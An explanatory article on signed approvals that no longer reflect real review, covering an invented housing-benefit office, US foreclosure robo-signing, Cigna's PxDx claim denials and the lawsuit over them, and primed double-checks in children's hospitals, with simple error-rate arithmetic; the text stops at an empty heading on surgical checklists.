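# Attestations without review in automated decision pipelines

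## What an attestation claims and how it can become false

An attestation is a recorded statement, by an identified signer, that someone checked something or that something is true. A pharmacist's initials on a label are an attestation, and so is the "approved" mark that a programmer leaves on a colleague's code. People often act on such statements without seeing the check themselves, because repeating every check usually wouldn't be worth the effort. Software now drafts many of the decisions that people sign, often faster than anyone can read them, so people can keep signing decisions they no longer check.

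ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), an internet standard for logging signed statements about software, quotes that definition beside a narrower one from computer security, in which a machine signs measurements stored in its own hardware. Only the ISO sense involves human judgement, because somebody must decide that the requirements are met before the statement is made. Detachment occurs when the statements continue but the review they report has stopped or shrunk.

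### The parts of an approval

In an invented housing-benefit office, a tenant applies for help with the rent and uploads a payslip. Software reads the payslip, works out the tenant's income and drafts a letter awarding a monthly sum. This draft is the item. A caseworker, Dana, has to compare the draft with the payslip and either approve it or send it back. The comparison is the review, and Dana is the signer. The claim is what her approval stands for, in this office the sentence "I have reviewed this decision and approve it". When she approves the letter, the system stores a record of her name, the time, the claim and the letter.

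A relying party is anyone who acts on the attestation without repeating the check. Dana's office has several: the payments team that releases the money, the tenant who takes on a lease because of the award, and the auditor who visits a year later. Birkholz and colleagues also class the auditor as a specialised kind of relying party. An auditor who confirms that each letter carries a valid approval still relies on Dana for everything the approval is about.

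"Review" here means examining an item closely enough to notice a defect, with the power to refuse the item. This excludes someone who reads every page but cannot refuse the item, and someone who can refuse it but sees only a name and a total. European data-protection law draws a similar line, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and organisations might want to avoid the restriction by adding a person at the end. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), a token gesture does not count. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that explicit approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the system.

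### One approval, followed to the audit

The software mistakes a tenant's weekly payslip for £310 for a monthly one. It therefore underestimates the tenant's income by more than three-quarters and drafts an award that is far too high. The draft goes to Dana's queue. She opens the payslip, sees the word "weekly" and sends the draft back.

Suppose the morning is the same except that Dana presses "approve" without opening the payslip. She sees only a line in a list, with the tenant's name, the award and a green tick from the software. The system records her name, the time and the statement that she reviewed the decision. The payments software checks that an approval exists and releases the money, and the letter goes out. Fourteen months later an auditor draws 60 decisions from the archive, including Dana's, and passes all of them after confirming that an authorised caseworker approved each one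 before the first payment.

Dana approved the draft without comparing it with the payslip, and the system recorded nothing about the time between the draft appearing on her screen and her pressing the button. Every later step used her approval as input, but none used the comparison, so none could fail because it was missing. Except perhaps for the timestamps, the archive would look the same if she had read every payslip that morning.

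Thokozile Phiri drew this distinction in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), posted on a European Commission discussion platform. She wrote that an organisation may be able to document that oversight occurred and still be unable to show what it looked like at a given decision. Royce Priem replied that what the reviewer saw, and whether the reviewer could still intervene, are lost unless something records them when the decision happens. A forum thread is weak evidence of how many organisations have this problem, and this one gives no figures, but Priem's point doesn't depend on them. For example, Dana's auditor cannot recover from the archive what was on her screen.

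### Who signed, what they signed, and whether they looked

Many approval systems attach a digital signature to the record, and people tend to think it proves more than it does. The software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the letter and combines it with a secret key that only Dana should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if the award has changed by even a penny. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification of these methods, describes signatures as a way to detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer. The recipient can also use the signature to show a third party that the claimed signer produced it.

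The signature can establish whose key was used and what was signed, but not whether the signer examined the letter. It is computed from only the letter and the key, so it is equally valid whether Dana spent ten minutes on the payslip or never opened it.

Authenticity and truth are separate properties of an attestation. A signature is authentic if it came from the signer and nobody has altered the content since, but the signed statement may still be false. The W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, makes this distinction in its specification for digital credentials such as licences and diplomas. The specification defines "verification" as confirming that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer, which does not imply evaluating whether the claims are true. The party receiving the credential has to decide by its own rules whether to rely on them.

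Publishing the signatures does not close the gap either. In the architecture that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a service checks the signature on a statement, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to a log that nobody can rewrite, and returns a receipt. The service may check the contents against its own rules, but it doesn't have to, and the contents may be encrypted. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by accident, and that registration proves only that the issuer produced them. They expect an indirect benefit, since an issuer with a reputation to lose has reason to review carefully before signing something it can never withdraw. That incentive works when somebody eventually discovers the falsehood, which in Dana's office would depend on a tenant complaining about being paid too much.

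Many systems leave it unclear what the signer claimed. US food and drug regulation does better than most. eCFR's *Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An inspector can then at least tell which statement to test.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had begun putting a "Reviewed-by" tag on some code changes, but Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, wrote that it had not yet brought much value because nobody had discussed what it meant. Under his draft definition, reviewers stated that they had carried out a technical review, had raised any concerns with the submitter and were satisfied with the response, and knew of no serious issue that argued against including the change. They expressly did not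 guarantee that the code would work. Ojeda, in *docs*, a later patch to the kernel's contributor guide, explained that a maintainer may use a weaker tag, "Acked-by", to show that they are fine with a change they have not reviewed as thoroughly. Someone who only skimmed the code could therefore truthfully give an "Acked-by" but not a "Reviewed-by".

### Forgery, honest error and detachment

If the wrong letter reached Dana's tenant with an approval on it, there are several possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

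Someone else may have used Dana's key or login, which is forgery. Digital signatures exist largely to prevent this, and better control of keys and passwords helps. Or Dana may have opened the payslip, looked at it properly and missed the word "weekly". This is an honest error, and training or a clearer screen might help. If her attestation were worded like Corbet's, it would even be true, because it would state only that she had carried out a review, not that the letter was right.

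In the remaining case, detachment, Dana used her own key to sign the letter that went out, but without any review. New passwords won't fix this, and neither will training her to read payslips if she doesn't open them. Her attestation is false even when the letter is correct, which is easy to overlook. If the software gets 96 letters in 100 right, nobody has cause to complain about 96 of her 100 unreviewed approvals. The practice draws attention when the errors are serious enough for someone to contest, as with foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials that people signed in bulk.

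The line between attesting without review and honest error is not perfectly sharp. Suppose Dana reads the award but never the payslip. She would stop a monthly award of £40,000 but pass one based on a weekly wage misread as monthly, so her review covers absurd totals but not misread payslips. It makes little sense to ask whether a person "reviewed" an item without asking which defects they could have noticed from what they read.

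### How the review wears away

Detachment usually happens gradually, without a decision to stop checking. Say Dana starts with 35 drafts a day at twelve minutes each, which takes seven hours. The office buys faster software and the queue grows to 90, leaving under five minutes a draft. She begins to open payslips only when an award looks odd. Few awards do, and nothing bad happens. After some months she is approving from the list. Each change was small, and the previous weeks seemed to justify it.

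*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern oversight saturation. The paper is about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, but the mechanisms it lists would also apply to a benefits office. Reviewers come to over-trust automated output and stop forming their own view, a tendency called automation bias. Repeated requests for approval tire them until they respond by reflex. In time they may lose the skill to judge the work. Reid and colleagues warn that this can develop unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

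*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015), a candid US Army study, describes the same drift with no AI involved. It draws on conversations with scores of officers about the compliance reports they sign. An earlier study had found that company commanders had 256 days in which to complete 297 days of mandatory training. Admitting the shortfall was seldom an option, so officers kept signing. One captain described squads of nine in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that every member had a certificate. The evaluation system also required regular counselling sessions, which three people had to confirm on a form. The quarterly sessions hardly ever happened, and officers made up the dates, taking care to avoid weekends.

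Wong and Gerras write that an officer's first false sign-off may bring a twinge of concern, but after enough of them officers become "ethically numb" and use a signature as a tool for getting through the bureaucracy. Distance makes lying easier, and they expect that most officers would be more comfortable ticking a false box on a checklist than telling a superior the same thing face to face. They think a digital signature puts more distance between the signer and the lie than a handwritten one. Many of the people who received the reports knew the data were wrong because they had filed such reports themselves. The account of how honest people come to sign false statements is persuasive, but it rests on conversations, so it cannot show what share of Army signatures were false. Wong and Gerras inferred the effect of digital signatures from behavioural ethics and did not measure it.

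A false attestation is sometimes a deliberate lie. Wong and Gerras say that officers lie, and a man who invents a counselling date knows there was no counselling. Dana's case is less clear, because she may sincerely believe that glancing down the list is what the office means by review, and her managers may believe it too. Sometimes the fault lies in the job itself. Green (2022) compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which reports that finding, adds a case from its author's own software in which no one meant to deceive anybody. An approval queue designed to reserve certain decisions for people failed an audit that asked, among other things, whether the person could decide without a forced default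 or an impossible queue.

Intent matters a good deal to a court or a disciplinary panel, but much less to the relying party, who has the same worthless approval either way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a work on software that AI models build and test, therefore judges by conduct. It holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process. This rule of thumb needs a large number of decisions. If errors are rare, fifty approvals without a refusal prove little, but ten thousand are hard to explain if the operator was reviewing.

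### Four quantities

How much protection a signing step gives depends on a few numbers, which Dana's office can illustrate with 1,000 drafts.

- The defect rate, p, is the share of items that are wrong before review: if 40 of the 1,000 drafts contain a mistake, p is 4%.
- The review rate, r, is the share of signed items that somebody in fact reviewed: if Dana compares one draft in four with its payslip and signs the rest unopened, r is 25%.
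- The catch rate, d, is the share of defects that a review finds when it takes place: if she spots eight of every ten mistakes in the drafts she does compare, d is 80%.
- The effective catch rate, rd, is the share of all defects that the signing step stops: here it is 20%, so about 8 of the 40 mistakes go back and 32 go out with her approval.

The last figure assumes that Dana has no hint of which drafts are wrong when she chooses which to open. If she can spot likely mistakes, she will do better. An office that reviewed every draft but caught only one mistake in five would also have an rd of 20%, and its tenants would receive as many wrong letters. But its attestations would be true, while three in four of Dana's are false. An auditor needs these same quantities to work out how much a clean sample proves, and the approval log alone contains none of them.

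## Decisions made by a system and signed in bulk

Dana's office is invented, but bank regulators found much the same practice in American mortgage lending. In late 2010, examiners from the Federal Reserve and three other agencies visited 14 large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and start foreclosure proceedings when a borrower stops paying. The 14 servicers handled nearly 36.7 million mortgages, more than two-thirds of the market. Many of the people who signed sworn statements about borrowers' debts had not checked the debts, a practice the press called "robo-signing".

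### Sworn statements about a debt

In many states a lender must go to court before it can take a house. Often the servicer files an affidavit, a written statement under oath, instead of having someone testify in person, and the judge decides the case based on that statement.

The servicer's computers held the record of payments, fees and balances. An outside law firm typically drew up the affidavit with the amounts filled in. An employee of the servicer, or of a company that specialised in foreclosure paperwork, signed it. A notary, an official who witnesses signatures, then certified the signing, and the law firm filed the document with the court.

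The signers swore to the amounts and also declared that they knew the facts personally or had reviewed the relevant books and records. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in its *Consent Order* (2011) against Citibank that in many cases neither was true. Citibank serviced four million home loans. The OCC also found that many documents were improperly notarised, including some that people had signed with no notary present. Citibank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The Federal Reserve reported similar failures at most of the 14 servicers, and some documents stated that the signer was under oath when nobody had administered one. One document could therefore contain two false attestations, the signer's about the records and the notary's about the signer.

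Volume explains much of this. Depending on its size, a servicer handled from 100 to more than 25,000 foreclosure actions a month, and examiners commonly found too few people to review, sign and notarise the affidavits. They also criticised an undue emphasis on output and deadlines. A signer in that position had a finished document to sign and many more waiting. The judge and the borrower saw only the finished document, and the borrower might have been trying to work out how much money would stop the foreclosure.

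Some of the false statements did not help the servicer. Before 2010, law firms in some cases filed sworn claims that the promissory note, the borrower's written promise to repay, had been lost or destroyed, although proper documentation existed. The truth would have made a simpler case, so it is more likely that nobody checked before filing than that someone lied.

### When the debt was real

The examiners also read about 2,800 foreclosure files. The borrowers were seriously delinquent, and the servicers generally had documents showing they were entitled to foreclose. Some affidavits stated a different debt from the one in the servicer's records, but the difference was typically less than $500, and the error hurt the borrower in only about half of those cases.

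So an affidavit could be false while the foreclosure it supported was justified, just as Dana's unreviewed approvals were false even when the letters were correct. A servicer whose records are mostly accurate can keep filing such affidavits for years, because few borrowers will have a wrong figure to complain about.

The missing reviews may have done harm. Examiners found a small number of foreclosure sales that should not have happened. Some of the borrowers were covered by a law that protects people in military service, some had just filed for bankruptcy, and some had been approved for a trial of lower payments. A signer who looked through the whole file might have stopped the sale, while one who only compared the debt with the ledger might have missed all of these problems.

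The finding about delinquency is also limited because the examiners did not analyse each loan's full payment history. They could have overlooked payments that a servicer had credited wrongly or fees that had pushed a borrower into default. "Seriously delinquent" largely meant delinquent according to the same records that the signers had not opened. The sample was not random either. Examiners chose some files because of complaints or because they came from areas with many foreclosures, and picked the rest by judgement. The Federal Reserve itself warned that the review could not provide a reliable estimate of how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead.

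The examiners learned mainly from interviews with signers and the servicers' assessments of their own procedures that signers were not checking what they signed. They would not have learned this from the affidavits. At most of the servicers, they could not find a clear trail from the figures in court filings to the internal records.

Examiners found weaknesses in internal auditing at all 14 servicers, and the few audits conducted missed the fundamental problems. The servicers also did little to supervise the law firms. Those that did monitor a firm often checked things like whether it answered promptly and carried liability insurance. Some servicers assumed that the investors who owned the loans were monitoring the firms, and checked only that a firm was on the investors' approved list.

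### What the regulators ordered

The agencies took formal action against all 14 servicers in April 2011. The OCC required Citibank to have procedures to ensure that every factual claim in a sworn statement was accurate, that notaries followed state law, and that each figure could be clearly traced to its source. The bank also had to ensure that signers had personal knowledge or had reviewed its records "when the affidavit or declaration so states".

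In principle, the bank could meet that last condition either by having its signers do the reviews or by no longer claiming that they had. A truthful affidavit such as "our computer shows this balance and I have not checked it" would satisfy the OCC, though a court might well refuse to decide a case on it.

Other parts of the order addressed why the reviews had stopped. Citibank had to measure whether it had enough staff and reassess workloads twice a year. It also had to examine how it paid outside firms, to ensure that fees reflected accuracy and not just volume and speed. In 2012 the five largest servicers, including Citibank's parent, reached a further settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Its servicing standards required signers to review reliable records themselves and banned incentive pay that encouraged haste.

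Each servicer also had to hire an independent firm to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and find the borrowers harmed by errors. These reviews might have produced the missing estimate, but in 2013 the regulators ended most of them before they were complete and had the servicers pay borrowers instead.

### One action, many signatures

The foreclosure signers at least signed documents one at a time. In batch signing, software lets a person approve many items with one action, without opening each one.

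Say Dana's screen lists 50 drafts, with a box beside each and another marked "select all". She ticks that box and presses "approve". The system then stores 50 approvals, each with a statement that she reviewed the decision. A tenant who receives one of the letters cannot know about the other 49. Refusing a single draft takes Dana more work than approving all 50, because she must untick it, open it and give a reason.

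At most, Dana judged the list as a whole. She may have noticed that it was the usual length and that none of the awards looked absurd, so a single attestation about the list might be true. But the system issues 50 attestations, one for each letter. Batch signing isn't always wrong, since 50 items may be alike in every respect that matters. Deciding whether they are is difficult, and a court is now considering that question in the case of Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers.

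### Cigna's PxDx system

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna dealt with the cost of these reviews. A nurse would normally screen a claim, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, would review it. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests.

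Alan Muney, then a Cigna executive, and his team drew up a list of procedures and the diagnoses that justified them. The company called it PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim and flags any pair that isn't on the list. Flagged claims go to a medical director for sign-off. The reporters and Cigna broadly agree on this much, but they disagree about what the medical director does with the flagged claims.

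Former employees said the medical directors did not see patient records or use medical judgement. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Two others complained that the claims lacked basic information such as race and gender. Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

ProPublica took its figures from internal Cigna documents. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. Monthly spreadsheets listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

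In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test. If an ordinary denial really cost a few hundred dollars to process, reviewing each of these claims properly would have cost more than it saved, so the denials would save money only if nobody spent much time on them.

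The patient received a letter, signed by a medical director, stating that the treatment was "not medically necessary". Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got one after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

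His case is one denial out of hundreds of thousands, so it does not establish how often PxDx denials were wrong. He is a doctor and kept challenging his denial, but most patients would never have found out if theirs was wrong, because few appeal. Cigna expected only 5% to do so, according to an internal document.

### What Cigna says its doctors did

Cigna told ProPublica before publication that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It later published a rebuttal calling PxDx a simple process that speeds up payment to doctors. According to Becker's summary, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the process covers about 50 common, low-cost services and pays correctly coded claims automatically. The rest go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. The review happens after treatment, so the company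 is refusing payment rather than care.

The company has since given a fuller account in court. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which outlines each side's case, Cigna's lawyers wrote that medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. The lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted that it had used the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

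If Cigna's description is right, its doctors could have caught a software fault that flagged a valid pair of codes. They could not have noticed that something in a patient's history justified the test, because they were not looking at the history. Cigna's lawyers say that medical directors "can and would" reverse a denial on appeal when they receive information showing medical necessity. So by the company's own account, the doctor who signs the original denial sometimes lacks information that would change the decision.

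Cigna has a serious argument for letting a rule decide these claims, but not for putting a doctor's signature on each letter. Its coverage policies draw on published research, and if a policy excludes a routine screening test without certain diagnoses, a doctor who reads the whole file may reach the same result at much greater expense. Muney said that reviewing every denial by hand would require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine. In asking the court to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) cited his explanation that the system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the medical judgement went into the list, Cigna could tell patients that their claim failed a coverage rule and name the doctors who wrote it, although according to the lawsuit its plans promised something else.

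### The lawsuit

Six patients brought the surviving version of the case and want to make it a class action for everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. They allege that Cigna's plans promised medical-necessity decisions "by a Medical Director" and that software made them instead. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna's reading of the plan, under which software could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language. A California statute also reserves such denials for licensed professionals, and Drozd wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could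 not even oversee the software.

The ruling is not yet a finding against Cigna because, as Courthouse News explained in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), a ruling at this stage does not decide the merits. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and the 1.2-second figure came from the complaint. Drozd interpreted the promise as requiring more than a doctor's click on a decision made by software, but whether Cigna's doctors merely clicked is still in dispute.

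Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the patients their benefits, because they had not identified any term in their plans that entitled them to payment. He let two other claims proceed. One alleges that Cigna breached its duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to follow the plan's terms. The other alleges unfair competition under California law. The patients may therefore be able to win by showing that the review was missing, without proving that any denial was wrong. The foreclosure cases were similar, in that the debt was usually real but the review had not taken place.

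Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost most of their case because the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims. One of Cigna's medical officers stated that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter and that these three patients had no such letter on file. The patients argued that Cigna routinely hid its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence.

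Another plaintiff left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class status by 29 October 2026 and that written argument continue into March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut, and the parties are sharing witnesses. As of August 2026, neither side's account of the doctors' work had been tested at trial.

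### What the law asks of the clinician who signs

The California statute in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. It does not specify what that person must do before deciding, so an insurer could read it as requiring only that person's signature, as Cigna in effect did.

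California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, supplies much of what was missing. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, as applicable, the patient's clinical history. Approving a list of mismatched codes seems to fall short of this. But an insurer could argue from the words "as applicable" that nobody needs a patient's history to judge a routine blood test.

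Other states have followed with rules of varying strictness.

| Law | In force | Rule on denials |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
| Maryland HB 820 | 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care, or replace the health professional's role |
| Nebraska LB 77 | 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity |
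| Arizona HB 2175 | 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy with a signature, because an insurer can say that a doctor's approval was a further basis for the denial. Arizona's is the hardest, because a medical director who approves 50 denials with one click has not reviewed each one individually, whether or not the denials were justified. The Texas wording looks strict but leaves open whether software "partly" makes a decision when it selects the claims and a doctor approves them in bulk. It probably does under Drozd's reasoning.

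These rules are hard to enforce. California and Texas allow regulators to inspect the software, which should reveal how it flags a claim but not whether the doctor opened the file. Neither California nor Arizona sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator who asks for proof of review may well receive a list of signed denials, which would not show that the doctor read the files.

State insurance law generally does not bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even when they hire an insurer to run the plan. Federal rules for those plans require a health professional's involvement mainly on appeal, when the plan must consult one who did not take part in the original denial. If only one patient in twenty appeals, as Cigna expected, the other nineteen depend on whatever the plan promises about the first decision, so the wording of Cigna's plans matters a great deal in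 the California case.

Medicare is the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Its rules require private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. They also require a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review a denial before the plan issues it, though an outsider would usually see only the signed result.

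Traditional Medicare seldom required approval in advance before WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial that began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Under the terms the Medicare agency announced in 2025, software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, which should correct some mistakes.

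The agency clearly wants a clinician's judgement behind each refusal, but it pays the companies a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for quality. A careful clinician costs a company wages, plus its share of the savings whenever the review turns a refusal into an approval. In 2011 the OCC was concerned enough about this kind of incentive to make Citibank examine how it paid its foreclosure lawyers.

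## Second signatures in hospitals that repeat the first

When one person may sign without looking, an obvious remedy is to require a second signature. For decades, children's hospitals around the world have had a colleague check the dose before a nurse gives certain medicines. The second check often amounts to agreeing with the first, even though nurses have better reasons to check than the foreclosure signers had, since the patient is in front of them and a wrong dose can do serious harm.

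### What a second check can add

Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The child needs 120 mg, which is 6 ml of a liquid containing 20 mg per ml. The nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, works out 210 mg and draws up 10.5 ml. She shows a colleague the syringe and says, "Ten and a half mil for 21 kilos, can you check?" The colleague confirms that the calculation is right and that the syringe holds 10.5 ml. Both nurses sign, and the child gets 75% too much of the drug.

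The colleague has made a primed check, which is a second check by someone who already knows the first person's answer. In an independent check, she would have worked out the dose from the prescription and the chart before hearing that answer. She would have got 6 ml, and the mismatch would have led them both to recheck the weight.

If each nurse, working alone, catches 80% of errors, the first nurse misses 20%. A second nurse who works independently catches 80% of those, so 4% (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If she only repeats the first nurse's conclusion, 20% still get through. The chart carries two signatures in both cases, but out of 1,000 errors, 40 reach a patient in the first case and 200 in the second.

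More generally, the share of errors that gets through is (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂), where d₁ is the first nurse's catch rate and d₂ is the second nurse's catch rate on the errors the first one missed. The second nurse's d₂ can differ from her catch rate when she works alone. She might catch 80% of all errors on her own and still catch none of the ones that reach her with a colleague's wrong answer attached.

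Even nurses who check separately may miss more than 4% of errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that any nurse catches them, but each nurse catches only 60% of the other half, which might involve two drugs with similar names. Each nurse still catches 80% of errors overall, but two nurses working separately both miss 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, twice the textbook figure.

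A second check can even let more errors through if the first nurse is less careful because she expects a colleague to check too. If she catches 70% of errors instead of 80%, and the colleague just repeats her result, 30% of errors get through, compared with 20% if she had checked carefully alone.

### Five thousand doses at a children's hospital

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) measured how often nurses check independently. Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted the kind of check each time. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

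Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses made one for 3,332 of them. Counting completed checks would put compliance at about 94%, but only 36 of the checks were independent.

| Check on doses that required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The double-checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a mandated double-check than without one, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The result for the potential severity of errors was similar. Westbrook and colleagues concluded that primed checks conferred no benefit over a single nurse's check. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the margin includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish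 whether independent checking works.

Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, so the mandated checks in the study took about 355 hours. The nurses were clearly doing something in that time, but they seldom did the one thing that could have exposed a colleague's mistake. Cigna's critics could cite 1.2 seconds per denial as a sign that nobody was reading, but a time log from this hospital would not have raised suspicion.

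By contrast, among the 1,577 doses that did not require a double-check, the odds of an error were 29% lower (margin of uncertainty 5% to 46%) for the 416 that nurses chose to double-check. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because something worries her gets more attention from her colleague than one who asks because policy requires it. But nurses also made more of these voluntary checks when they were not multitasking, which may itself reduce errors. The study used a regression to adjust for such differences, which reduces the problem but cannot fully remove it, because the checks were not assigned at random.

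### The steps that nurses skip

Reported adherence to required double-checks at other hospitals ranges from about half to nearly all, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies. Some of that variation comes from how researchers measure adherence. They frequently count a double-check as done if someone documented it, whether or not the second nurse worked independently. Rates measured this way count attestations, so Westbrook's hospital would score high.

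Observers at a British children's hospital looked at each step separately. Nurses double-checked at least 90% of the time on 11 of the 15 steps. The lowest rate was for calculating the dose, which the second nurse did independently in only about 30% of cases. In the example of the 12 kg child, an independent calculation would have caught the error, but comparing the syringe with the first nurse's figure would not have.

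Nurses give practical reasons for not completing independent checks. In a survey of 48 nurses, 85% blamed interruptions, 83% blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was often not available. An independent check requires a colleague to leave her own patients, find the chart and redo the calculation, and if she has two minutes, she only has time to look at the syringe.

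Differences in rank also weaken the second check. Junior nurses told researchers that they were reluctant to challenge senior ones. A junior nurse who calculates 6 ml after an experienced colleague has said 10.5 ml may well assume that the mistake is hers, so an independent calculation helps only if she is willing to mention the discrepancy.

Nurses skip some second checks deliberately. Nurses in Dutch hospitals described judging the risk and asking for a second check when the drug was dangerous, the calculation difficult or the patient fragile. They skipped it when they knew the drug well. This is a defensible use of limited time, and it fits Westbrook's study, in which voluntary checks had better results. It becomes a problem if routine doses still get a second signature without the check. The Dutch nurses also sometimes checked retrospectively, when it may have been too late to refuse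 the dose.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that hospitals define independent checking, require it mainly where the risk is higher, and provide the staff to do it. Double-checking is popular, but the evidence for it is limited. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies. One found an association between double-checking and fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses double-checked.

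Technology can supply some of the independence. Dutch nurses said that barcode systems could complete five of the seven steps in their double-check by comparing the scanned patient and medicine with the electronic record. The first nurse's beliefs don't affect the result, but the comparison can't catch an error already in the record, such as a mistyped weight.

### Two readings of one signature

A nurse who checks carefully may still be checking something other than what readers of the chart assume. In *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018) studied drips at 16 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, and discussed the local rules with staff.

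Under one trust's policy, a second clinician's signature was meant to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug with the correct pump settings. The nurses in the discussion thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe. Staff there agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

Suppose someone sets a pump to ten times the right rate. The second nurse has compared the bag with the prescription, found it correct and signed, so her attestation is true as she understands it. A doctor who reads the chart as the policy intends believes that two people have checked the pump, when perhaps only one has. More diligence from the second nurse would not help, because she has already done everything she thinks the signature requires, so the wording of the attestation has to make clear what she is claiming.

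Pharmacy staff at the same trust wanted to replace the title "second checker" because they felt it suggested a lesser role that merely confirmed the first person's work. They preferred "second administrator", meaning someone equally accountable who would be expected to do their own thorough check. The trust had not tried the new title, so it is unclear whether it would change what people do.

The 16 trusts had different rules for double-checking. Two allowed a single nurse to check most drips and reserved double-checks for riskier cases. Another required two people at every stage from cupboard to bedside, which its staff admitted was not always practical. Only one had a detailed appendix explaining what an independent double-check involved. Furniss and colleagues learned this from conversations and did not systematically observe the checks, so they can't say how often nurses at any trust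 followed the rules.

### Surgical checklists on paper and on video

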